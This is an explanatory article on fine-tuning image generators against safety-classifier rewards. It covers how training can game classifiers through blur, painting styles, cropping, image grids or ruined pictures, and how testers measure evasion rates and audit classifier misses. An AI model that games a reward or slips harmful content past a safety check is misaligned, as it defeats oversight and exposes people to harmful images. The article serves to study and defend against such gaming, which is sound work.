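# Image generators gaming safety-classifier rewards during fine-tuning

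## How an image generator is trained against a safety classifier

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include nudity and gore that the network can reproduce. Safety fine-tuning is a further round of training meant to remove that ability. One method uses a second network, the safety classifier, to score each generated picture for harmful content. The score sets a reward, which is high when the classifier finds little harm and low when it flags the picture, and training adjusts the generator to raise the average reward.

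Training against a safety classifier can fail because the classifier's score is only a proxy for what people would see. A blurred, cropped or heavily stylized image can score as harmless even though people still recognise the content. A ruined image also scores as harmless. Training that raises the score can therefore produce a generator that is no safer or is no longer very useful.

Developers can instead filter harmful images out of the training data or put a filter on the generator's output. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) object in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that data filtering is expensive at scale and hard to extend to new kinds of content, and that an output filter leaves the generator unchanged. Anyone who holds the generator's weights can switch the output filter off. This is the main argument for changing the weights, and it applies most strongly to models that developers release for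 download.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains for newcomers that training corrupts real images with noise and generation reverses the corruption. Random noise is added to a clean image $x_0$ in small steps until almost nothing else is left, and this end state is called $x_T$. The network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy image and its caption.

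To make a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove some of it, and repeats, often for fifty steps. The network receives the prompt, written $c$, at every step, which is how the picture comes to match the words. Stable Diffusion, the open model family that most safety research uses, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result into pixels.

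Many newer generators use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise towards an image. The only difference that matters much for safety training is that the usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic. The same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, which causes problems for one family of training methods.

Fine-tuning starts from a finished generator and changes its weights, the numbers that fix what the network computes. Changing all of them takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition alongside them. Where a layer used to compute $W_0x$, it now computes

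$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

with $A$ and $B$ two thin matrices and only those two open to change. A layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix holds a million numbers; a LoRA addition of rank 4 holds 8,000. Because the addition is separate, it is also adjustable. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scaled it up and down to move smoothly between the original generator and the fine-tuned one. The untouched original, usually called the base model, stays available for comparison.

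Some methods leave the generator unchanged. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) freezes it and trains a small separate network that intervenes at intervals during denoising. Each time, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to suppress the part of the noise estimate that points towards unsafe content. The reward still comes from safety classifiers, so training can still exploit their errors, but it has far fewer weights to adjust.

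### The training loop

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) fine-tunes an image generator with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, with no correct answers to copy) to try to remove sexually explicit content. Han and Li describe it as the first attempt to do this with reinforcement learning. The program draws a prompt from a pool of a few general terms, such as "nudity" and "erotic". The generator makes images for the prompt, and an open classifier scores each one. The safety reward is a weighted sum of two of the classifier's scores, with a positive weight on "Neutral" and a negative weight on "Porn". The program then uses the reward to update the generator and repeats the process.

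The quantity the loop tries to raise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\,[\,r(x_0, c)\,].$$

This expression is the average reward $r$ over many draws, each consisting of a prompt $c$ from the training prompts and a finished image $x_0$ that the generator with weights $\theta$ produces for it. Harm affects the average only through $r$, so an image that the classifier scores as clean counts as clean, whatever it shows. The choice of prompts also matters, because the loop scores only what the generator produces for those prompts, and any effect on other requests is a side effect.

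Han and Li add a second term to the safety reward, which rewards the generator for keeping the harmless part of the image. Their classifier detects only a limited range of content, so they expected that the safety term alone might push the generator towards arbitrary pictures. They also found that plain reinforcement learning was slow to remove the harmful concepts thoroughly, so they added a small trainable layer that acts on the last four tokens of the encoded prompt.

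### Two ways to update the generator

The loop leaves open how a score turns into a change in the weights. The first family of methods, policy gradients, works by trial and reinforcement. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version that much later work builds on, denoising diffusion policy optimization or DDPO. They treat denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step the network's output defines a bell curve of possible next images, centred on its best estimate, and the sampler draws one of them. Since the curve is known exactly, so is the probability of the draw. After the last step the finished image gets its reward, and the update is

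$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make a particular draw more probable. Multiplying it by the reward makes draws that lead to a high-scoring image more probable and draws that lead to an image with a negative reward less probable. Every step in the chain gets the same credit, so if the classifier flags one corner of the picture, the formula does not identify which step put the offending content there.

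DDPO needs only a number from the classifier, so the classifier can be a closed service or a program that nobody can inspect. Black and colleagues demonstrated this with rewards such as the file size of the compressed image. They reuse each batch of images for several updates, correct for changes in the generator since it made them, and clip the correction so that no single update is too large. Han and Li use the same scheme in ForceForget.

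Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the more common variant, came from language-model training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought it to flow-matching image generators in *Flow-GRPO*. A deterministic sampler gives no probabilities to raise or lower, so *Flow-GRPO* adds noise at each step while preserving the distribution of images at every stage. It also reduces the computation needed for training by using 10 denoising steps, then returns to the full 40 afterwards. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

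GRPO differs from DDPO mainly in what it does with the score. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images, and each image's reward becomes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four images from one prompt score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training reinforces the first image, discourages the last and ignores the middle two. If four images from a more harmful prompt score 0.10, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02, the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces the 0.10 image as much as the 0.9 image, even though the classifier rates the 0.10 image as almost certainly harmful. If all four images score alike, each score minus the mean is zero, so the group provides no training signal.

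For safety training this has a practical attraction. Kumar and colleagues report that rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones, so that ordinary updates overcorrect and damage unrelated abilities. Comparing images only with others from the same prompt removes the difference in scale. (Their own reward does without a dedicated safety classifier: it measures how well the image matches a version of the prompt that they have shifted mathematically towards "safe" descriptions.)

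The second family of methods calculates how each of the generator's weights affects the score, instead of relying on trial and error. This is possible because a safety classifier is usually a neural network, like the generator, so the whole calculation from the generator's weights to the score is differentiable. Clark and colleagues' version, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), follows the gradient from the score back through the finished image and into the denoising steps. Going back through all 50 steps takes a lot of computation and can make the gradients grow uncontrollably, and they found that using only the last step made the most efficient use of computation.

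On a reward for attractive pictures, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement-learning methods of Black and colleagues. Clark and colleagues also tried DRaFT with other rewards, including one for removing objects from a picture, which is close to the goal of safety training. However, the method needs access to the classifier's internals. A moderation service that returns a score over the internet supplies no gradient, so a developer using one has to go back to policy gradients or train a local model to imitate it.

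The choice of gradient also matters for gaming, because a policy gradient can only reinforce pictures the generator has produced, while a direct gradient indicates which pixel changes would move the classifier's output most, even if the generator has never made such a picture.

### What the classifiers return

Safety classifiers differ in what they look for and what they output. NudeNet, the most common in this research, draws boxes around exposed body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Users choose a cut-off (Han and Li count detections above 0.6), and an image with no box scoring above the cut-off counts as clean. NudeNet does not detect violence or hate symbols.

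Whole-image classifiers score or label a picture without locating anything in it. NSFW_Detector, for example, returns scores for classes of sexual and neutral content. Q16 takes image features from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and labels the picture as appropriate or inappropriate across many kinds of harm. It therefore covers a much broader range of content than NudeNet, but its label doesn't identify what is wrong with the picture.

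Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that compares the finished image with 17 preset unsafe concepts and blocks the image if the match is too close. This pass-or-fail result is awkward to use as a reward because, under GRPO, a group of images doesn't change the weights if they all pass or all fail. The similarity scores used to decide the result are more useful for training.

Han and Lee score images with a weighted average of the scores from NudeNet, a body-part detector, and OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that runs on OpenAI's servers. Calling the service at every denoising step would be slow, so they train a small network to predict the combined score from the partly denoised image, and use the original two classifiers to score the final image.

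The most flexible option is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. Black and colleagues used one called LLaVA in 2023, though not for safety. It described each generated image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. They pointed out that in principle the model could be asked any question. To test ForceForget, Han and Li ask such a model whether the picture shows the requested scene without nudity.

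### Reward hacking and the usual measurements

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to represent. Lamba and colleagues describe it as the generator exploiting quirks of an imperfect scoring model. The term doesn't imply intent, since training only adjusts the generator to increase its score.

Researchers have also seen image generators game rewards unrelated to safety. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make attractive pictures, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of a single high-scoring picture. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues define the problem as a reward that rises while image quality or diversity falls. That definition fits rewards for beauty or accuracy, but with a safety reward, the pictures can stay sharp and varied and still show the harmful content, so safety work needs to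 distinguish more outcomes.

The results often include a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, or list of numbers, and the score is high when the two vectors point in a similar direction. A falling CLIP score on harmless prompts is a sign that safety training has damaged the generator. The score is harder to interpret on harmful prompts, because a picture that properly leaves out the requested nudity also matches the prompt less well. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a basic conflict between following the prompt and being safe.

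Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ. A standard image-recognition network extracts features from every image, and the FID is the distance between the two sets' feature statistics (their means and how the features vary together). A lower FID means the sets are more similar. Han and Li compute FID and CLIP score for ForceForget using 6,000 ordinary captions from the COCO collection. Because FID describes a whole set, a set with a low FID can still include a few very bad pictures.

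Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, is a set of 4,703 prompts for testing whether a generator produces harmful images. Many of them are long descriptions in which neutral words far outnumber harmful ones, so a filter on words alone does poorly. Researchers usually generate one image per prompt, run NudeNet on the results and count the exposed body parts it detects, so one image can add several to the count. Kumar and colleagues report that their training cut nudity detections from 646 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 15. The drop in detections matches the drop in nudity that people would see only if NudeNet misses about as much in the new images as in the old ones.

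### What developers disclose

Companies that sell or release image generators reveal little about this stage of training. The most informative account is Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), about the FLUX.2 family of downloadable models. The company reports "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" against nonconsensual sexual images of real people and child abuse material, and a 77 to 98 percent fall in vulnerabilities from earlier versions of the same models. It does not name a reward or a training method. Its measurements come from human labelers and cover nearly 4,000 prompts. The labelers also recorded how the model avoided requests, for instance by cropping the picture or obscuring part of it, and the company used those records to refine the fine-tuning. It does not publish how often each response occurred.

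The model card for Google DeepMind's image generator *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety mitigations, along with supervised fine-tuning and filtering. The critic could well be a safety classifier, but the card doesn't identify it or specify the reward.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes three safeguards: filtered training data, checks that refuse requests before generation, and a separate model that inspects inputs and finished images and blocks those that break the rules. It describes no safety reward for the generator. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult sexual prompts, the system relied mostly on blocking. It showed no image for 89.1 percent of the prompts, a safe image for 10.4 percent, and an unsafe image for about 0.5 percent. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Pro Model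 Card* likewise mentions filters on prompts and outputs, and its *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* mentions using safety classifiers to clean training data.

Outsiders cannot tell from the documents of Black Forest Labs, Google DeepMind and OpenAI whether any of them trains its image generator against a safety classifier's score. The public evidence on the results of such training comes from research papers, many of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that is far weaker than anything these companies now offer.

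## What counts as gaming the classifier and what counts as becoming safer

A fall in nudity detections like the one Kumar and colleagues reported could come from pictures of clothed people, blurred nudity, noise or a mountain. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether each picture passes the classifier, whether people still recognise the harmful content, and whether the picture still shows the rest of what the prompt asked for.

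| Outcome | Classifier passes the image | People recognise the harm | Rest of the request appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Either way |
| Destruction | Yes | No | No, and nothing in the picture is usable |
| Substitution | Yes | No | No, the picture shows a different subject |

If the prompt is "a nude woman reading by a window", an image of a clothed woman reading by a window counts as removal. An image of a woman who is still plainly nude, but in soft focus so that the detector misses the nudity, counts as evasion. A grey smear counts as destruction, and a bowl of fruit counts as substitution.

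Evasion and destruction are both gaming. Destruction counts even though it removes the harm, because a generator that answered every prompt with static would get a perfect safety score. Substitution is a different kind of failure. The picture is harmless and usable, so the generator has become safer, but also less useful. For some prompts, substitution doesn't reduce usefulness either. ForceForget trained on bare terms such as "nudity", which leave nothing harmless to depict, so a landscape is as suitable as any other harmless picture.

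*ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) gives examples of destruction and substitution from earlier safety methods. ESD often produced pictures of wood texture. SalUn and Selective Amnesia produced an unrelated clothed person, much like the original model's output for the prompt "a photo of a person wearing clothes". None of the three methods trains against a classifier's reward, so these examples show the outcomes but not gaming.

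Ranking methods by a detector's count can be badly misleading. On the sexual prompts in I2P, NudeNet found no nudity in 100 percent of SalUn's images, 99.1 percent of ESD's and 97.8 percent of ShieldDiff's. By that measure, SalUn and ESD were the two safest methods in the comparison, even though they drew irrelevant people and wood grain. The CLIP score on the same prompts was 27.3 for the original model, 26.1 for ShieldDiff and 19.1 for SalUn. SalUn's drop is large enough to suggest that it lost the rest of the requested content along with the nudity.

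Gaming is judged over a whole training run, whereas the four outcomes describe individual pictures. Every base model makes some harmful pictures that the classifier misses, so one such picture from a fine-tuned model is little evidence of gaming. The run gamed the classifier if the score rose without a matching fall in the harm people see, or if it rose because the pictures degraded. As with other reward hacking, this definition doesn't depend on intent.

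### The evasion rate

The evasion rate puts a number on the disguised images:

$$E = P(\text{people judge the image harmful} \mid \text{the classifier passes it}).$$

To estimate the share of passed images that are harmful, a tester collects images that the classifier passed and has people judge them. This share means little by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a base model makes 1,000 images from risky prompts and people judge 600 of them harmful. The classifier flags 500 of the 600 and misses the other 100, with no false alarms. Three fine-tuned models then get all 1,000 of their images past the classifier:

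| Model | Images passed | Harmful among those passed | Evasion rate | Harmful share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 500 | 100 | 20% | 60% |
| Model A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 1,000 | 350 | 35% | 35% |
| Model C | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 60% |

Model A replaced every flagged image with a clean one. Model B replaced half of them with clean images and disguised the rest, and Model C disguised them all. The classifier gives all three models a perfect score.

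Model A's evasion rate is 10 percent, half the base model's 20 percent. Its remaining harmful images are ones the classifier already missed, so changing them would not have raised the reward. Model B became safer but also gamed the classifier. Its harmful share fell by 25 points while its flagged share fell by 50, so half of the apparent improvement is real. The evasion rate alone, which rose from 20 to 35 percent, would make Model B look more dangerous than the base model.

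The total harmful share has two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = E \cdot P(\text{pass}) + P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) \cdot P(\text{flag}).$$

For the base model this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.6, and most of the harm is in the images that the classifier flags. Safety training pushes the flagged share towards zero, so the second term disappears and the evasion rate becomes almost equal to the total harmful share. The base model's evasion rate covers only the less harmful half of its images, while the fine-tuned model's covers nearly all of them, so a tester needs both numbers for both models, on the same prompts.

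A model can lower its evasion rate by destroying images, without learning to make safe ones. If Model C turned half of its harmful images into static, for example, its rate would fall from 60 to 30 percent. Real classifiers also flag some harmless images, such as beach photographs. A generator that stops making those photographs improves its score with no change in harm. It has become less useful without evading the classifier, but comparing the flagged share with the harmful share makes this look like gaming.

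### What people recognise through blur and disguise

Evasion happens only if people can see what the classifier missed. Some of the best measurements of what people can see come from research on blurring or repainting images to spare content moderators distress.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) gave online workers 180 images, split equally among sexual, violent and safe content and including both cartoons and photographs. In each of six conditions, five workers put each image into one of four categories: sex and nudity, graphic content, safe for general audiences, or other. Workers were 11.5 percentage points less accurate under a medium blur, and 26.9 points less accurate under a strong one, than workers who saw sharp images. Those who could undo the strong blur, for instance by moving the mouse over part of the image, did about as well as those who saw no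 blur.

So a medium blur hides fairly little, at least when the task is to name the broad kind of content. The comparison with generated images is limited, because the researchers had already removed ambiguous pictures, which would probably be harder to classify than the rest when blurred. Workers could also have mistaken safe pictures for harmful ones, so the lost accuracy is not all missed harm.

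Removing colour seems to hide less. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried greyscale and blurring in live content reviews at Google (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). Das and colleagues report that moderators working in greyscale still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively, but the moderators could switch back to colour, so this is weaker evidence about greyscale alone.

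In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) set a harder task. They showed violent images through five filters to 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, and asked them to describe each image in their own words. Participants also rated negative feelings, such as distress and fear, for both the filtered image and the original. Separately, they rated how disturbing four other images were under each filter.

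| Filter | Could describe the image | Fall in negative feelings | How disturbing, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white drawing | 97.2% | 30.4% | 1.98 |
| Blur over the disturbing part only | 96.3% | 25.5% | 3.37 |
| Coloured drawing | 82.2% | 18.0% | 2.44 |
| Painting | 81.3% | 38.0% | 2.69 |
| Blur over the whole image | 6.5% | 26.1% | 3.00 |

The first two columns of figures use a single, different image for each filter, so small gaps between filters aren't meaningful. The gap between full blur and the other filters is too large to dismiss. Only 7 of the 107 participants could say what the fully blurred image showed, while someone looking at the drawing could report a dead man on the floor and flip-flops on one of the people beside him.

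The full-blur result looks much worse than the one from Das and colleagues, probably in part because the tasks differed. The blurs may also have differed in strength. A patch of skin colour may be enough to pick "sex and nudity" from four options, but it is not enough to describe a scene. An evasion rate will therefore depend on what the tester asks people to do. Naming the category is more relevant to a content policy than describing the scene.

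Disguised content can be easier for people to spot than for a classifier. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 1,860 pictures of ordinary scenes, each meant to form a hateful word or symbol when viewed as a whole. Three annotators found the hidden messages in 1,571 pictures. They saw 1,031 straight away and the other 540 only after blurring the picture or zooming out.

Q16, the best of six moderation classifiers, caught 69.6 percent of the hateful words and 84.6 percent of the symbols when an image showed them plainly, but only 20.9 and 24.5 percent when a scene hid them. None of nine vision-language models caught more than 10.2 percent of the hidden ones. Q16 missed about 1,208 of the 1,571 hateful pictures. Even if it passed all 289 pictures in which the annotators found nothing, about 81 percent of the images it passed would be hateful, which is a lower bound on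 this evasion rate.

That is an extreme figure from a set of pictures that people made to hide something. It shows that an image generator can produce images that people recognise and classifiers pass, but not that reward training would lead a generator to produce them. The annotators also knew which messages to look for, unlike someone who comes across one of the pictures online. It is also debatable whether the 540 less visible pictures should count as fully recognised.

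### Cases that need a written policy

A safety-tuned model can produce blurred images without gaming a classifier. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a mosaic to stop text-to-image models from producing sexually explicit pictures. As Han and colleagues describe it, the training uses sets of three images (one nude, one censored and one harmless) to steer sexual content towards the censored version. The mosaic is intended, and no classifier's score drives the change. If the mosaic is coarse enough, people see less harmful content.

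If a model trained on a NudeNet reward produced the same mosaic, its developers would be surprised and would have to find out what it hid. A viewer would see the same picture either way. In both cases, a tester has to check whether people can recognise the nudity through the mosaic and whether the rest of the scene is intact.

SafeGen preserves the rest of the scene poorly in the examples that Han and colleagues show. It masked the whole picture for "beautiful woman" and for a prompt that included the words "safe for work, no nudity". Their paper presents a competing method and does not report how often this happens on harmless prompts. NudeNet still found nudity in about one in six of SafeGen's images for the sexual prompts in I2P, so the mosaic does not always appear where it should.

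A nude in the style of an oil painting is harder to classify as gaming or as becoming safer. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tests safety classifiers on about 10,000 real and generated images, calls it "an open question" whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. It labels images by content and intention, regardless of style. Classifiers trained on photographs often pass such artistic images, so the choice of labeling rule can change whether a large number of images count as evading the classifier or as removing unsafe content.

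The painting arguably counts as harmful because people can see what it shows. Sarridis and colleagues turned a violent image into a painting, and four in five participants could describe the image. Das and colleagues gave their workers a definition of sexual content that covers any visible private parts and makes no exception for art, and they applied it to cartoons.

The argument against calling this gaming is that the change in style does reduce one kind of harm, the distress an image causes viewers. Painting cut negative feelings more than any other filter in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, though on a single image. *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images and Videos Through Stylization* found that edge-preserving smoothing made the pictures less repulsive to lay people while keeping what surgeons needed to see. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*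 found that turning videos into cartoons reduced moderators' negative emotions. The first version of *SafeGen* (2024) shows most of its explicit images in a painting style to make them less offensive to readers.

Whether a switch to a painted style counts as gaming the classifier or becoming safer depends on the harm the policy is meant to prevent. If the aim is to avoid shocking viewers, a painted wound is a partial improvement. If the aim is to stop people making sexual images of someone without consent, the change of style does very little, because the painting still depicts that person. A policy might also allow nudity in art, in which case a painted nude would never have counted as harmful.

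The developer has to write down what counts as gaming before training. Otherwise, if the generator starts producing nudes as paintings, it is too easy to decide afterwards that painted nudes are acceptable. Checking the prompt also helps. An oil painting is unremarkable if the user asked for one, but if the prompt asked for a photograph and the base model produced one, the fine-tuning caused the change in style.

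A cropped picture might show only two faces and bare shoulders, yet make it obvious that a sexual act is happening outside the frame. A detector that looks for exposed body parts would miss it, and a policy written purely in terms of exposed anatomy would allow it. The picture could still meet the definition used by Das and colleagues, which covers "any obvious sexual activity" as well as visible body parts. Black Forest Labs had its labelers record cropping as one of the ways its model avoided a request, which at least keeps such images separate from ordinary safe ones.

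The partial blur in the study by Sarridis and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It covered only the disturbing part of the image, and 103 of 107 people could still say what the image showed, mostly from the parts left clear. Partial blur also had the highest disturbance rating of the filters compared. Hiding the worst region leaves much of the harm in place when the rest of the image reveals what was hidden.

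When a generator reduces gore to coloured shapes, the type of change depends on what people still see. If they see a body, it is evasion. One participant described the painted image as "An injured person" and added that its lack of clarity was part of what made it disturbing. If nobody sees a body, the harm is gone. The change is then removal if the image still shows a recognisable battlefield without the wounds, and destruction if it shows only red and brown patches.

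In a fair test, someone who hasn't read the prompt first describes the picture, because people who have read it tend to see what was requested. A second person who knows the prompt can then judge whether the picture includes the rest of the request.

People will also be unable to classify some images. *UnsafeBench* set aside 2,786 of the 12,932 images it collected, mostly because annotators could not tell whether they were safe or unsafe, as with blurry pictures or unreadable text. It set aside 29 percent of the generated images and 13 percent of the real ones. Leaving these images out is reasonable when testing classifiers, but a test for gaming would lose the images in which destruction shows up, so it needs to label them separately and count them in the total.

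Agreement on the remaining judgments is far from perfect. Qu and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Their score was 0.47 across eleven kinds of unsafe content, even though the annotators were all co-authors working from the same definitions. The annotators of the hidden hateful messages answered a much narrower question and reached 0.78. If an evasion rate moves by a point or two after fine-tuning, the change could easily be due to who judged the images.

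## Checking what a classifier misses before using it as a reward

The best time to find out which harmful pictures a safety classifier lets through is before fine-tuning the generator, because afterwards the generator may produce mostly such pictures. A developer who finds the misses early can retrain the classifier on them or choose another one.

An audit of the classifier has four steps: listing the harms the policy covers, matching them to the classifier's categories, counting the harmful generated images the classifier passes, and measuring how its score changes when an image's presentation changes but its content does not.

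### Matching the policy to the classifier

A developer has to list the harms to check for before testing a classifier, because classifiers and datasets use different definitions of harm. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image safety model, includes pictures that another dataset labels as sexual or violent but don't violate ShieldGemma's policy. A developer who tested the model against that dataset's labels would record these pictures as misses, even if the model had applied its policy correctly.

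*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines its benchmark categories in unusual detail. A sex scene with the genitals covered by a mosaic still counts as adult content, while a painting of an exposed person counts as normal. Under those rules, a generator's nudes would still be harmful if it learned to cover them with mosaics, but not if it learned to render them as paintings.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues matched five small, purpose-built classifiers to the 11 categories of unsafe image in OpenAI's 2022 policy for its DALL-E generator, which range from hate and violence to political content and spam. They read each classifier's documentation and training data, because a label such as Q16's "morally negative" is too vague to match directly. They found that Q16 covers nine of the 11 categories but not sexual content. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's safety checker cover only sexual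 content.

A classifier can miss an entire category of harm. Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on image collections that each contain one kind of harm. NudeNet's accuracy was zero on self-harm by hanging, weapons, cigarettes, gunmen and violence. Q16 scored 63.9 percent on the violent images and 6.5 percent on the sexual ones. If NudeNet supplied the whole reward, violent images would receive the full reward for safety. *InGuard* (2026) warns that developers still need to test separately whether these classifiers cover gore.

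### Counting misses on generated images

Qu and colleagues ran the five classifiers and three vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V) on the 10,146 images that their annotators had labeled safe or unsafe. About half were real images from the web, and half came from Lexica, an online gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion pictures. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of flagged images that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful images that the classifier flags:

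$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the scores for sexual content, without Q16:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

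Stable Diffusion's filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet all did worse on generated images, the only kind a reward scores during fine-tuning. Q16's score on violence fell from 0.693 to 0.612. But LLaVA did better on generated images, as did MultiHeaded, a classifier trained on 800 images that all came from image generators.

Part of the decline could come from the smaller share of harmful images in the generated set, since F1 tends to fall when harmful images are rarer. In the sexual category, 69 percent of the real images were harmful, compared with 61 percent of the generated ones. This effect is probably small, because a filter that caught 80 percent of harmful images and wrongly flagged 27 percent of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.83 on the real images and 0.81 on the generated ones. Stable Diffusion's filter dropped to 0.727 on the generated images.

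Qu and colleagues tested NudeNet's simpler whole-image classifier rather than its body-part detector. Safety papers that count exposed body parts use the detector, so the NudeNet scores of 0.650 and 0.596 are weak evidence about how much the detector misses.

F1 is also a poor guide to choosing a reward. A developer needs to know both how often a classifier misses harmful images and how often it flags harmless ones. On hateful images, Q16 had an F1 of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423, yet Q16 missed 30.6 percent of the hateful images and GPT-4V missed only 14.4 percent. GPT-4V scored lower because it flagged 42.5 percent of the harmless images, compared with 16.6 percent for Q16. As a reward, Q16 would leave more harmful images unpenalised, while GPT-4V would push the generator away from more harmless ones.

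In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report image classifiers' recall for each type of harm. They ran a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that led DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion to produce harmful images. Five trained raters judged each of about 1,500 submissions. Seven proprietary classifiers then scored the images, and an image counted as flagged if any one of them gave it a harm probability above 50 percent.

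Recall was 99.5 percent on harmful images that the raters tagged as sexual (about 4 misses in 795) and 58.8 percent on those they tagged as violent (about 100 misses in 243). The sampling error on the violent figure is roughly six points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The raters could give an image several tags, and the classifiers might have flagged some violent images for nudity, so recall on violence itself could be even lower. Only ten harmful images had the hate tag, and the classifiers flagged three of them.

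Quaye and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the competition images. It missed 60 percent of the images that people marked unsafe, compared with about 28 percent for the seven proprietary classifiers. These rates are much higher than a developer should expect on ordinary prompts, because the participants were searching for harmful images. The checker looks mainly for sexual content, so many of its misses were outside its range.

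A developer can check a classifier against a modest number of human labels. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labeled 400 randomly chosen generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the agreed labels on 59.0 percent of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5 percent, and a service called Moderation API on 89.2 percent. The researchers used Moderation API for the rest of their study.

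Overall agreement with human labels can hide what a classifier misses. If 90 percent of the sample is harmless, a classifier that passes everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Sampling passed and flagged images separately is better, with both drawn from the generator and prompts that training will use. The sample of passed images should be larger, because even if people find nothing harmful in 300 of them, the true share of harmful images among those passed could still be about 1 percent.

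Checking flagged images by hand shows how often training would penalize harmless ones. For *DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images, researchers hand-labeled 5,000 images to check a sexual-content detector. Only 31.5 percent of the images the detector flagged were unsafe by the annotators' standard.

### Keeping the content and changing the presentation

Qu and colleagues grouped the images that classifiers got wrong. Among the generated ones, many showed sex or violence in an artistic style, and many were grids of smaller pictures. The researchers ran a small experiment to see whether these features caused the errors.

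Researchers started with 40 realistic images from the web, 20 sexual and 20 violent. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector had correctly flagged the sexual images, and Q16 the violent ones. Stable Diffusion's editing function turned each image into six oil-painting versions, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.6. Each image also appeared in grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, which brought the total to 360 variations.

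Qu and colleagues then checked by hand that the painted versions still showed the original content. They kept 17 originals and 153 variations, nine for each original. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and as the grids grew finer.

The hand check is the most useful part of this design. It removed 23 of the 40 originals, presumably because painting had changed the content of at least one version. Without it, the experiment would have counted some images as misses even though they no longer showed anything harmful.

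Seventeen originals is a very small sample. One image moving from flagged to passed changes the accuracy by about 6 points, and each classifier's result is probably based on fewer than 17, since the sexual and violent images went to different classifiers. The experiment started only with images that the classifiers got right, so accuracy began at 100 percent and could not rise. The general decline as the effect grew is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

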